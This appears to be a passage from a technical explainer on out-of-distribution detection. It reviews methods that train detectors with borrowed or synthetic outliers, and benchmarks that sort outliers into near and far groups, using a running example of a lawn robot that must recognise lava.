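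- On simple images such as handwritten digits, the ordinary classifier needed many auxiliary images, while hypersphere classification did well with one.

Alice's sensor, which gives only a few numbers per cell, is closest to the last case. She would do better to draw a region around her normal readings than a boundary between them and the borrowed outliers.

Large pre-trained networks can make auxiliary images unnecessary for some kinds of data. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, can compare a photograph with two phrases, "a photo of something" and one that names the normal class. Liznerski and colleagues found that this gave an AUROC of 98.5% on CIFAR-10 without further training, but only 59.0% on handwritten digits. They caution that such networks may already have been trained on the kinds of anomalies in the test.

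### Two subspaces

Shen and colleagues' method, RecOE, normalises the classifier's internal features and then learns two sets of directions, one that accurately reconstructs the features of normal inputs and one that does the same for auxiliary outliers. Additional losses apply when the outlier directions reconstruct normal inputs too well, when the normal directions reconstruct outliers too well, and when the two sets overlap. The novelty score is the reconstruction error under the normal directions minus the error under the outlier directions.

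At a 5% false alarm rate, RecOE missed 4.4% of outliers on CIFAR-10 and 36.3% on ImageNet. Its advantage was largest on near-OOD images for ImageNet, where it missed 41.2% and Mahalanobis++ missed 71.2%. On far-OOD images, Mahalanobis++ was slightly better, missing 27.9% compared with RecOE's 31.5%. On ImageNet, a version of RecOE that used only the normal directions missed 38.2%, and one that used only the outlier directions missed 76.6%, so RecOE's performance there seems to come mostly from describing the normal data.

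Shen and colleagues also tried a less convenient auxiliary set, with 100 ImageNet classes as normal data and 800 other ImageNet classes as the auxiliary outliers. RecOE missed 63.6% of the test outliers and plain outlier exposure missed 69.2%, but RecOE had the lower AUROC, 80.8% against 85.8%, so the better method depends on the false alarm rate. Shen and colleagues conclude that RecOE doesn't depend solely on a diverse auxiliary set. The test is weak support for this because it changed the normal data as well as the auxiliary set, and both methods missed most of the outliers.

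### Apple leaves

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* tests borrowed outliers on a practical task. The normal data are 15,675 photographs of apple leaves, divided into four disease classes and one healthy class. The auxiliary outliers are 1,600 photographs from ImageNet-O, a collection of images chosen because ImageNet classifiers misjudge them with high confidence. The test outliers come from three other collections, one each of cars, textures and flowers. All the methods use the same small network, pre-trained on ImageNet.

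| Method (AUROC) | Trained on outliers | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | No | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Separate yes-or-no output per class | No | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy score with two target levels | Yes | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| WOODS | Yes, mixed with leaves | 77.7% | 87.4% | 76.2% |
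| Extra class for outliers | Yes | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

The study names the energy variant as the strongest practical method and treats the extra class only as an "upper bound", because that method assumes the outliers are known and labelled during training. But outlier exposure and the energy variant used the same 1,600 images, also marked as outliers, so the extra class belongs in the comparison. The extra class's near-perfect result conflicts with the finding by Hendrycks and colleagues that an extra "reject" class was less competitive than ordinary outlier exposure. The leaves all come from one collection and the outliers from others, so the network may have learned to recognise the collection, in which case it might flag an apple leaf from another orchard.

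Some of the gain over the softmax score did not require outliers. Replacing the softmax with separate outputs raised the AUROC for flowers from 41.5% to 79.4%. (The softmax score is 58% in the study's text, which would make this gain smaller.) The distance to the five nearest training images, measured in the original classifier's features, reached 81%, almost as much as outlier exposure. Energy training raised this distance score to 98%, so it had changed the features as well as the output. Shen and colleagues found the opposite ranking of the two outlier methods, with the energy variant missing more outliers than plain outlier exposure on both CIFAR-10 (18.2% against 13.8%) and ImageNet (66.9% against 61.9%).

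### Choosing the data and resetting the threshold

If the amount of borrowed data is limited, it should be as varied as possible. For Alice, a few readings from each of 50 terrains would probably help more than thousands from snow and water. She cannot tell in which direction lava will differ from her normal cells, and each new terrain may cover another direction.

She should make the borrowed readings resemble her own in everything except the terrain. If the snow readings come from another make of sensor, the network can separate them by the sensor's noise instead of by the snow. Ideally she would record the other terrains with her own robot. Very close outliers are risky when there are only a few of them. Liznerski and colleagues found that the single images that worked worst as training outliers often had colour patterns similar to the normal ones.

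Borrowed collections often contain normal items, which harm detection. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used CIFAR-10 as normal data and Tiny ImageNet as the auxiliary set, without removing images of CIFAR-10's categories. Outlier exposure then missed 50.5% of test outliers, with an AUROC of 88.9%. An ordinary classifier trained without outliers did better, missing 46.0% with an AUROC of 92.9%.

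Shen and colleagues used the same pair of collections, and in their test outlier exposure missed only 13.8% of the outliers. The two tests used different networks and some different test collections, and they also defined "outlier" differently. Peng and colleagues sorted the test images by what they show, so an image of a CIFAR-10 category counted as normal even if it came from another collection. A detector that had learned to recognise the collection would do well in Shen's test and badly in Peng's.

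Peng and colleagues cleaned the auxiliary set using the network's energy scores. If an image looked more familiar than 90% of the labelled normal images, they added it to the normal data. If it looked less familiar than 70% of them, they kept it as an outlier, and they discarded everything in between. Together with an extra loss and a second round of training, this reduced the misses to 13.1%. When they discarded no middle group, the figure was 20.5%. The rule would be dangerous if the borrowed data contained lava that the network took for dirt, because it would add the lava to the normal data. Alice could avoid this by checking the borrowed recordings by hand.

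The weight λ matters mainly because real networks are imperfect. In the formula above, changing λ changes every score but not their order, so a new threshold would cancel the effect. In practice, too much weight on the outliers disrupts the main task. In the apple-leaf study, a high λ combined with a high learning rate made the classifier give nearly equal probabilities to ordinary leaves. Training with outliers from the start also failed to converge on that study's roughly 10,000 images, although Hendrycks and colleagues had found that this usually works better than adding them later. On CIFAR-10, it had reduced their false alarms at 95% detection from 9.5% to 6.2%. A cautious approach is to train the classifier first, then add the outliers at a low learning rate, and choose λ using outliers that appear in neither the auxiliary set nor the final test.

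The extra training changes the scores of normal inputs too, so Alice has to set the threshold again from her calibration set, which she must not have used in either round of training. The false alarm guarantee then holds regardless of which outliers she borrowed.

To see what the new threshold catches, she needs terrains from a source she did not use for training. If she only set aside a random tenth of the borrowed recordings, the detection rate would mostly measure how well the network had learned those particular terrains.

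## Generating artificial outliers

Alice can borrow only recordings that already exist, but she could instead make outliers from her own normal data. Researchers have done this by generating either new values for the network's internal features (feature space) or new inputs, such as images, which they send through the whole network (input space). Both methods need a rule for how outliers differ from normal data, which amounts to a guess about how the hazard will differ.

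### Sampling the edge of the normal features

The standard feature-space method is virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), which Xuefeng Du and colleagues introduced in 2022. Karzanov and Detyniecki describe how it works:

1. Fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class.
2. Draw random points from each Gaussian and keep only the least likely ones, from its tails.
3. Compute the energy score of the normal features and of these virtual outliers.
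4. Train a small function of the energy to tell the two groups apart, and add its error to the classifier's usual loss.

The method assumes that a hazard's features lie just outside the bell curve of some known class. Suppose Alice's two features are greenness and heat, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a terrain. If she keeps the least likely 1% of draws, they form a ring just over three units from each terrain's average. Dirt and grass are only four units apart, so dirt's ring passes about one unit from the average grass cell. Training on those draws would teach the network to reject ordinary grass.

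The ring also contains hot points, which would help detect lava. But separating dirt, grass and target cells doesn't require heat, so the classifier's features may not include it. The virtual outliers enter the network after it has computed the features, so they can't train the earlier layers to record heat.

In practice, VOS often adds little to the energy score it builds on. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (Regmi) reports AUROCs for the two methods that are within one point of each other on all six image collections tested. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with ImageNet as the normal data and a 5% false alarm rate, VOS missed 41.3% of outliers and the plain energy score missed 39.9%.

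Non-parametric outlier synthesis (NPOS), which Tao and colleagues proposed in 2023, drops the Gaussian assumption. In the same ImageNet comparison, NPOS started from the image-and-text network CLIP and missed 37.9% of the outliers. A simple score computed from CLIP without extra training missed 43.9%.

*BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) instead places outliers between the known classes. It mixes the features of two inputs from different classes, h = λh₁ + (1 − λ)h₂, with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1. In a fully trained classifier, the class averages tend to lie at equal distances from a common centre, spread as far apart as possible. With ten classes, a point halfway between two of them is then only two-thirds as far from the centre as either. *BootOOD* trains the network to place mixed features closer to the centre than normal ones. On near-OOD tests, it reached an AUROC of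 92.4% for CIFAR-10, against 90.7% for the nearest-neighbour score, and 83.1% for CIFAR-100, against 81.6% for the best listed score without extra training.

The rule is suited to detecting a new bird species that combines traits of known ones. For Alice, it would produce cells halfway between dirt and grass, which would help her detect dry lawns but not lava.

### Outliers at a measured distance

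Karzanov and Detyniecki's method, geometrically constrained outlier synthesis (GCOS), uses normal data to decide how far out to place each outlier. It first finds the directions in which the features of a class hardly vary, by sorting the directions by variance and setting aside the largest ones, which together account for about 90% of the total. It then places an outlier at μ + αv, where μ is the class centre and v is one of the remaining directions. GCOS picks the distance α at random from the range that puts the outlier's Mahalanobis score between the 95th and 99th percentiles of scores in a calibration set.

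Suppose that within a terrain, greenness has a standard deviation of 1 and heat has a standard deviation of 0.1. For two Gaussian features, the 95th and 99th percentiles of the squared distance are 5.99 and 9.21. Along the heat direction, α therefore lies between 0.1 × √5.99 ≈ 0.24 and 0.1 × √9.21 ≈ 0.30 units. Alice's network would learn to treat a cell that is slightly too hot as an outlier.

GCOS assumes that hazards differ from normal data in directions along which normal data hardly vary. Lava fits this assumption if the network records heat and normal cells all have about the same temperature. But if the lawn warms up a lot between morning and noon, GCOS would exclude heat from the directions it uses.

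Karzanov and Detyniecki tested GCOS on four near-OOD problems: digits in unfamiliar colours, unfamiliar dog breeds, manufactured goods with defects, and retina photographs showing other diseases. GCOS had an average AUROC of 93.5%, compared with 86.2% for VOS and 84.6% for the same kind of network without artificial outliers. On the manufactured goods, VOS reduced the AUROC from 94.9% to 80.4%. On the retina photographs, GCOS outperformed the other methods but still missed 73% of outliers.

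Some of the figures for rival methods are hard to explain. On dog breeds, the network trained without artificial outliers had an AUROC of 88% with the energy score, while a detector that uses the highest logit had 58%. The two scores are closely related, and in Regmi's six tests they never differed by more than 0.6 points. The rival methods may have been tested under less favourable conditions, so GCOS's lead over them is less certain than its lead over VOS.

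### Which guarantee the p-values add

In those tests, GCOS used the energy score. As an exploratory extension, Karzanov and Detyniecki replaced it with conformal p-values from a second calibration set not used in training. They computed a p-value for each class by comparing the new input with that class's calibration scores, and used the largest as the input's p-value.

This guarantees that the chance of a false alarm is at most the chosen limit, because a normal input's largest p-value is at least as high as the p-value for its true class. Like any conformal guarantee, this one covers only normal inputs, so it would hold even if the generator had produced useless outliers.

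Taking the largest p-value also means that no input can raise an alarm at a 1% budget if any class has fewer than 99 calibration inputs.

Karzanov and Detyniecki call their detection results mixed. Using p-values, the three versions of the method had AUROCs between 76% and 99% on the coloured digits. On dog breeds, two versions had exactly 50%, which is what identical p-values for every image would give. The third had 2.4%, so it almost always ranked unfamiliar breeds as more normal than familiar ones.

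### Images near the boundary

*Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early method for generating outliers in input space. It uses a small experiment on two clusters of points in a plane to explain why outliers should lie close to normal data. A classifier trained to be uncertain about 100 outliers scattered over a square with sides of 100 units remained overconfident in areas around the clusters. When the 100 outliers came from a square with sides of 40 units, the classifier was confident only on the clusters and uncertain everywhere else in the larger square.

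The smaller square has 6.25 times as many outliers per unit of area. With ten features instead of two, the same change would make them about 9,500 times as dense, so scattering outliers everywhere soon becomes impractical as features are added. Lee and colleagues suggest that the effect of a tight boundary might spread outwards, and the method assumes that a network that rejects inputs just outside the normal region will also reject those much further away.

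One way to generate artificial outliers uses a variant of a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator is trained to produce images to which the classifier assigns equal probabilities for every class, which pushes them away from normal data, and which the discriminator classifies as normal, which pulls them back. The best compromise lies at the edge of the normal data. Training alternates between the generator and the classifier, so each improves the other.

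At a 5% false alarm rate, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way caught 39.1% of images of scenes, up from 14.0%. A classifier of house numbers caught 98.9% of them, up from 46.3%. Lee and colleagues also trained the CIFAR-10 classifier with real house numbers as its outliers. It then caught 99.8% of house numbers but only 9.9% of images from Tiny ImageNet, down from 13.6%.

Generated images have improved a great deal since then. Li, Jiang and colleagues call their method SynOOD, and it builds on a model that can repaint parts of a photograph:

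1. A language model that can read images lists everything in a normal photograph except the main subject. For a panda, this might be bamboo, leaves and a railing.
2. The image model repaints the photograph using this list as its prompt.
3. An ordinary classifier computes the energy score of the result. The gradient of this score shows how to change the random noise from which the image model started.
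4. The system repeats the repainting three times.

The resulting image keeps the original's style and setting, but the surroundings replace the panda. Li and colleagues then fine-tune CLIP on 50,000 such images and an equal number of normal ones. They compare it with NegLabel, an existing CLIP detector that scores each image against both the normal class names and a long list of other words. Across four outlier collections, the fine-tuned model missed 14.3% of outliers, compared with 25.4% for NegLabel. The share missed fell from 35.6% to 12.1% on photographs of places but stayed at 20.5% on the SUN scenes. The main reported gain, 2.8 points in AUROC, is also relative to NegLabel. The best competing method in the same comparison was only 0.35 points behind.

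On a second benchmark, the miss rate fell from 25.7% to 17.1% for far-OOD images but only from 74.7% to 71.7% for near-OOD images, which the method was designed to detect. Its near-OOD AUROC was 77.6%, compared with 79.0% to 82.2% for four methods trained on all 1.2 million ImageNet images. Near-boundary outliers therefore seem to help detect distant novelty, as Lee and colleagues hoped, but leave most close cases undetected.

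Steering the images towards the boundary mattered. When Li and colleagues instead generated images in one pass from a list of unrelated words, the detector missed 21.9% of outliers on the first benchmark. Performance improved with more images up to about 50,000, then declined slightly.

### Destroying the object but keeping the background

Regmi's method, ASCOOD, needs no image generator or outside data. It computes the gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to each pixel, which shows which pixels matter most for recognising the object. It then adds a large multiple of this gradient to the image. This damages the object far more than the background but raises the classifier's score for the original class, so the classifier tends to be confident about the ruined image. ASCOOD trains it to be uncertain about such images instead.

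This assumes that a hazard appears in familiar surroundings but lacks the features that identify a known class. In the Waterbirds dataset, most water birds appear in front of water, so a classifier can learn to recognise the water instead of the birds. The outliers in that test have the same backgrounds without the birds. The table gives AUROCs from Regmi's comparison. In the aircraft and car tests, the outliers are aircraft or car models missing from the classifier's training data. The CIFAR columns use easier outliers, such as handwritten digits and textures.

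| Method (AUROC, %) | Aircraft | Cars | Waterbirds | Faces | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 85.8 | 86.8 | 77.7 | 82.5 | 80.8 | 91.6 |
| VOS | 85.4 | 86.4 | 78.7 | 82.6 | 81.4 | 92.0 |
| NPOS | 72.0 | 56.0 | 89.0 | 82.1 | 84.1 | 93.5 |
| Outlier exposure with real images | 82.9 | 85.6 | 92.6 | 70.2 | 86.8 | 92.8 |
| ASCOOD | 89.8 | 91.9 | 97.5 | 86.5 | 91.4 | 98.3 |

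ASCOOD does best in every column, with its largest advantage on Waterbirds, where the assumption describes the test outliers almost exactly. NPOS did worse than the energy score by 14 points on aircraft and 31 points on cars, so generated outliers of the wrong kind can make detection much worse. The direction of the change also matters. When Regmi subtracted the gradient instead of adding it, the AUROC on cars fell from 91.9% to 86.3%.

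For Alice, the classifier separates terrains by greenness, so the gradient would follow greenness. ASCOOD would therefore make grass cells too green and leave their temperature unchanged.

### Objects painted into street scenes

Unlike the methods above, *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) generates outliers from a list of named objects. The team asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street scene and got 90 kinds, including animals and household items. An image model then painted these objects into driving photographs, either on free stretches of road or in place of cars and other ordinary objects. A third model checked each result and drew a box around the new object. Finally, Ilyas and colleagues trained an object detector with one extra class for everything unusual.

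The checking step turned out to be essential. In 1,307 cases, the image model had painted another car where it should have replaced one. Leaving these cases in the unusual class lowered the detector's average precision for cars from 54.7 to 51.0. (Average precision is a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects, drawing accurate boxes and raising few false detections.)

Ilyas and colleagues tested the detector on real photographs of unusual objects. In a collection of road obstacles, it found 85.2% of the obstacles, while a detector trained without outliers found 25.5% and VOS found 2.9%. VOS can only judge objects that its detector has already drawn a box around, and that detector draws no box around most obstacles. On photographs collected from the web, which differ more from the training scenes, the new detector found 57.3% of the objects and the one trained without outliers found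 60.9%, but the new one raised 1,222 false detections and the other raised 6,772.

Twenty of the 90 words also described objects in the test photographs, so Ilyas and colleagues removed those words and trained again. One detector's average precision fell by at most 1.5 points on any test. When they removed 20 words that did not appear in the tests, it fell by less than one point. A second detector lost up to 3.6 points without the overlapping words and up to 4.1 without the others. They conclude that the variety of the list matters more than whether it includes the test objects. This is encouraging, but the remaining 70 words may well include some closely related to the ones they removed.

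A quarter of the painted images gave most of the benefit. Average precision on road obstacles was 12.0 without outliers, 46.4 with a quarter of them and 48.7 with all of them. On one of the three tests, though, the score kept rising up to the full set. Average precision on ordinary objects fell from 40.4 to 38.7 as the number of outliers increased.

### Outliers in text

A language model can also write outliers for a text system. Someone who runs a bank's chatbot might ask one for a thousand requests that have nothing to do with banking, then train or test a detector on them. The same model should rephrase the normal requests, so that the two groups differ in topic but not in style.

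Generating outliers as text or as painted objects assumes that the language model would list the hazard if asked for unusual things. This is a weaker assumption than that Alice would think of the hazard herself, because the model's training text covers far more than she has read about. But the model is unlikely to list a hazard that nobody has described, and it may also omit one that nobody considers unusual. Regmi makes a similar objection to image generators, which are limited in highly novel situations because they depend on the underlying model's knowledge.

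### Pixels or features

These methods are hard to compare because they differ in so many ways. *Know Your Space* (Narayanaswamy, Mubarka and colleagues, 2023) kept the network, loss and training settings the same and varied only the source of the artificial data. It used ten collections of medical images. The far-OOD test images showed other organs or came from other kinds of scanner or microscope, and the near-OOD images showed diseases or tissues left out of training.

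They made outliers in feature space as VOS does. They made outliers in pixel space by severely damaging training images, for example by cutting them into 16 pieces and shuffling the pieces. Some versions also trained on artificial *normal* data, either mildly altered images or points from the tails of the class Gaussians. The table gives the average AUROC over the ten collections, computed from their results.

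| Artificial outliers | Artificial normal data | Far-OOD | Near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | None | 67.6% | 58.0% |
| Features | Pixels | 72.8% | 62.0% |
| Pixels | None | 89.8% | 59.9% |
| Pixels | Pixels | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Pixels | Features | 98.5% | 86.5% |

Pixel outliers did much better than feature outliers on far-OOD images, which Narayanaswamy and colleagues attribute to the pixel outliers' greater variety. Without artificial normal data, neither kind did well on near-OOD images. Feature outliers alone did worse than guessing on four of the ten collections.

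The best combination labels points from the tails of the class Gaussians as normal, whereas VOS labels the same kind of points as outliers. On medical images, new patients with a known disease probably often have features in these tails, so a network that learns to reject such points will reject ordinary patients. The comparison isn't a fair test of VOS as published, because it used a different loss and Narayanaswamy and colleagues used one skin-image collection to set the energy levels for all the methods, but it shows that a point's label can matter as much as its position.

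### Choosing between detectors

Alice can also use artificial outliers, without training on them, to choose between several finished detectors. She sets each detector's threshold for the same false alarm budget and picks the detector that catches the most artificial outliers.

The choice of score can matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues tried five scores on networks trained with their mixed features. The length of the feature vector was the best score for CIFAR-10, with a near-OOD AUROC of 92.4%, and the worst for CIFAR-100, with 43.1%.

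Artificial outliers can reveal such a difference, but the result depends on how Alice makes them. She sets her two earlier detectors, one using only greenness and the other using greenness and heat equally, to 1% false alarms. She then makes outliers by shifting the greenness of dirt cells by four units, away from that of every known terrain. Both detectors catch roughly nine in ten, and the greenness-only detector catches slightly more. If she shifts the heat by four units instead, the detector that uses heat still catches almost nine in ten, while the other catches about 1%.

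She should therefore generate several kinds of outlier and check the results for each separately. If she included nine kinds of colour change and only one change in temperature, an average would hide the failure on heat. A detector that fails completely on one plausible kind is a worse choice than one that is slightly weaker on all kinds, unless she has a reason to rule that kind out.

### What it would take to generate lava

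Lava differs from Alice's terrains in several ways, and a generator would have to vary the right ones.

| Property of lava | What could generate it | Would Alice think of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Any image generator, or a change to the colour reading | Yes |
| Texture, such as crust and cracks | An image generator, or shuffled pieces of an image | Probably, if the robot has a camera |
| Heat | A change to the temperature reading | Only if she suspects that heat matters |
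| Movement | A generator of videos or sequences of readings | Probably not, since her terrains keep still |
| Sensors that disagree | Readings combined from different cells | Probably not, since her sensors always agree |
| Damage to the robot | A simulator with altered consequences | Not while she thinks of terrains as things to look at |

A language model would probably put lava on a list of unusual terrains, and an image model could then add it to photographs of lawns. Alice would get the right colour and texture without having thought of lava, but she would not get a temperature reading, because the image model produces only pictures.

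Unlike the other properties, the effect on the robot appears only after the robot enters the cell. An agent with a world model could notice that its movements no longer have the expected result, but in lava that would be too late. Simulated damage is still useful for deciding which artificial outliers the detector must catch and which, like the pot of gold, would only cause a needless stop.

If the sensor gives only a few numbers per cell, Alice can cover much of the table without guessing what the hazard is. She takes a normal cell and replaces one reading with a random value from the sensor's full range. Repeating this for every reading produces cells that are too hot, even if she never thought of heat as a danger. This method fails on photographs because changing random pixels only adds noise, which Hendrycks and colleagues found made poor auxiliary outliers.

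In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version with two sensors, lava reads as grass on one sensor and as target on the other. Changing one reading at a time would miss it because each reading is normal on its own. Alice can generate this kind of outlier by combining the first sensor's reading from one cell with the second sensor's reading from another. Three terrains give nine combinations. Three of these are normal, and grass with target is one of the other six.

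## Building test sets at near and far distances

Alice now has proxy outliers from terrains she held out, recordings she borrowed and cells she generated. She has to keep some for testing, and the detection rates she measures will depend on which ones she chooses. Snow looks nothing like her lawns, and a detector that catches all of it may still miss most patches of dry straw.

### The standard pairs

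Researchers call straw near-OOD and snow far-OOD, and they usually illustrate the difference with two pairs of image collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have different classes, but both come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so a CIFAR-100 bottle has much the same size, sharpness and framing as a CIFAR-10 frog. This pair is near-OOD. MNIST's handwritten digits differ from the frog in both subject and appearance, so they are far-OOD. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results on both pairs for a detector built on CLIP. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, its AUROC was 91.8% for CIFAR-100 and 100% for the digits. Swapping the two CIFAR collections made the task harder and lowered the AUROC to 84.2%.

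*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark, used in many later papers, that pairs normal datasets with near and far test sets. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far group contains handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and places. The paper's formal definition of out-of-distribution has no degrees. A distribution qualifies if nearly all of its inputs fall where normal data have almost no density. Both the bottles in CIFAR-100 and the handwritten digits meet this condition, so nearness has to be measured some other way.

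### Measuring closeness

One way to measure the distance between classes is to use WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree from general to specific. The Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) uses distances in this tree to pick a thousand "easy" and a thousand "hard" outlier classes for ImageNet. But distance in the tree doesn't always match how similar the pictures look. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) point out in *In or Out?* that "police dog" is neither parent nor child of any other dog class, although most of its pictures show German shepherds, which ImageNet already includes.

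For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues ran the detectors and grouped the outlier collections by how difficult they were to detect, because ImageNet's thousand classes are so diverse that "near" in meaning has no clear sense. The difficult collections, SSB-hard and NINCO (which Bitterwolf and colleagues made), went in the near group. Plants, textures and a varied collection called OpenImage-O went in the far group. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes the benchmark's groups as based on semantic distance. This fits CIFAR but not ImageNet, where near outliers are harder to detect because they were chosen for their difficulty.

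Winkens and colleagues proposed a measure in 2020 that avoids this circularity, the confusion log probability. They train several classifiers on the normal and outlier classes together, then check how much probability these classifiers give to the normal classes when they see an outlier. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) uses a version for a single normal class k:

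CLP_k = log( average of c_k(x) over the outliers x ),

where c_k(x) is the probability that x belongs to class k, averaged over the classifiers. Suppose Alice trains such classifiers on her three terrains plus straw and snow. If they give straw cells an average probability of 5% of being dirt, straw's value for dirt is log 0.05, or −3.0. If they give snow cells 0.01%, the value is −9.2. The higher value belongs to the closer terrain.

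These classifiers have an advantage over Alice's detector because they have seen labelled straw. Bitterwolf and colleagues show how much this can matter. A classifier whose training included fur seals recognised Galápagos fur seals as fur seals in 92% of photographs and mistook them for sea lions in only 6%. The best detector in the same study, built on a classifier trained on sea lions but not fur seals, accepted 98% of the photographs as normal. Alice should therefore treat any measure of closeness as a rough guide to which families of outliers to include. She can't compute one for lava at all, because each measure needs either examples or a name.

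### New objects and changed conditions

Straw is a new kind of object, while wet grass is a familiar one that looks different. Researchers call the first change a semantic shift and the second a covariate shift.

Most benchmarks count only new objects as outliers. Zhang and colleagues also tested detectors on normal data that included blurred images, images in other artistic styles and a newly collected set, all showing ImageNet's own classes. They labelled these as normal because a blurry dog is still a dog. The near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10%. The softmax score's fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, so many of these images must have received scores similar to those of real outliers. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a fault because a person would not call the dog novel, and an alarm stops the classifier from labelling images it can still recognise.

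Their own figures also support the alarms. The classifier was right about 76.2% of the ordinary test images, but only 54.4% when the test set included the altered images. A detector that raises no alarm on altered images lets all these extra mistakes through. Li and colleagues observe that detecting shifts has become popular where researchers could instead build models that cope with them, but Alice has to work with the model she has.

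For an agent, a new condition should count as an outlier if the agent's trained behaviour is no longer safe there. A robot that brakes correctly on dry grass may slide on wet grass and hit a greenhouse. In dim light the same lawn may be perfectly safe, and a robot that stopped every evening would be of little use. Alice can decide this separately for each condition. If the robot should keep going, she adds readings from that condition to the training data and the calibration set. If it should stop, she uses them as a family of outliers in the test.

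### Near and far results

The table gives AUROCs from Zhang and colleagues for five scores, including ASH, a variant of the energy score. The last column is the unweighted average over all five ImageNet outlier collections, two near and three far.

| Score (AUROC, %) | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | ImageNet, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 | 81.5 |
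| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 | 84.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 | 66.7 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 | 82.5 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 | 88.7 |

Someone choosing by the last column would prefer the nearest-neighbour score to the softmax score, even though it is five points worse on near outliers, because its advantage on the three far collections more than makes up for the loss. The older literature has the same bias toward far outliers, since most of the outlier collections it uses fall into Zhang and colleagues' far group.

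*Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, the apple-leaf study, treats flowers as the near set because a system that can't tell flowers from diseased leaves would be unreliable in an orchard. Outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 55.1% on cars, 27.6% on textures and 84.7% on flowers, an average of 55.8%. A classifier with a separate yes-or-no output per class, trained without outliers, had 90.4%, 66.0% and 74.5%, an average of 77.0%. Outlier exposure was 21 points better on average but 10 points worse on flowers.

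When researchers sort outliers by meaning, the near group is sometimes easier to detect than the far group. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the softmax score's AUROC was 80.3% for the near group and 77.8% for the far group. A good near result can also come from the choice of training outliers. Outlier exposure had the best near AUROC for CIFAR-100, 88.3%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its training outliers resembling Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near test collections. Its far AUROC, 81.4%, was lower than that of several methods that used no outliers in training.

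Zhang and colleagues count outliers as positive in this benchmark, so their FPR@95 is the share of ordinary images that trigger false alarms when the threshold is set to catch 95% of outliers. *AOE* (2026) reports identical AUROCs for the softmax score, so its FPR@95 probably follows the same convention. If so, catching 95% of the near outliers for CIFAR-10 would mean false alarms on 48.2% of ordinary images, and catching 95% of the far outliers would mean false alarms on 31.7%. For CIFAR-100, the figures are 54.8% for near outliers and 58.7% for far outliers.

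Newer detectors have improved most on far outliers. On ImageNet, the CLIP-based method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* had an AUROC of 96.7% and an FPR95 of 18.2% for textures, but 84.2% and 60.9% for NINCO. *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, a benchmark from September 2026, takes its outliers from ImageNet's own validation set. Across 21 scores that need no retraining, no combination of score and network reached an FPR95 below 64.4%. It was the hardest outlier set tested for each of the eight supervised networks, by 7 to 18 points.

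The ranking of scores also changed. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Mahalanobis scores were the best or within 2.3 points of the best for every network, and scores that reshape activations or weights, as ASH does, were the weakest group. In the table above, ASH is the best on ImageNet and Mahalanobis is the worst. The network probably explains part of the difference, since the table uses a ResNet-50 and Zhang and colleagues found that ASH became much worse on the newer transformer networks.

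### Normal objects among the outliers

Some apparent failures are mistakes in the test sets. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of a dozen ImageNet outlier collections for objects that belong to one of ImageNet's thousand classes. They found such objects in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% from Species (a collection of wildlife photographs), 41.6% from SSB-hard and 25.6% from the texture collection. Only the plant collection, with 2.5%, and OpenImage-O, with 4.9%, were nearly free of them.

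Sometimes a whole outlier class matches a normal one, as with hayfields in Places and hay in ImageNet. Other times a normal object appears incidentally in an outlier image, such as a zebra in a photograph filed under "striped". Comparing class names would catch the first kind of overlap but miss the second.

Contamination, where supposed outliers contain normal objects, penalises better detectors. One such image shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it, and "pole" is an ImageNet class. A strong network recognised the pole with high confidence, so its detector accepted the image and the benchmark recorded a miss. A weaker network didn't recognise the pole, so its low confidence was counted as a detection. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Species, the miss rate improved by 25.6% for the softmax score and by 33.2% for the Mahalanobis score. More than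 85% of one strong detector's recorded misses on Species were photographs containing a normal object. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* applies the same cleaning to 11 older collections, which lowered the average FPR95 from 22.6% to 12.2%.

This also affects the near results above, because half of the ImageNet near group is SSB-hard. Zhang and colleagues used 980 of its thousand classes, so their version may be somewhat cleaner than the one Bitterwolf and colleagues checked, but some of the near failures in the table were probably correct recognitions. Zhang and colleagues also sorted the collections by difficulty, so contamination may have helped put SSB-hard in the near group.

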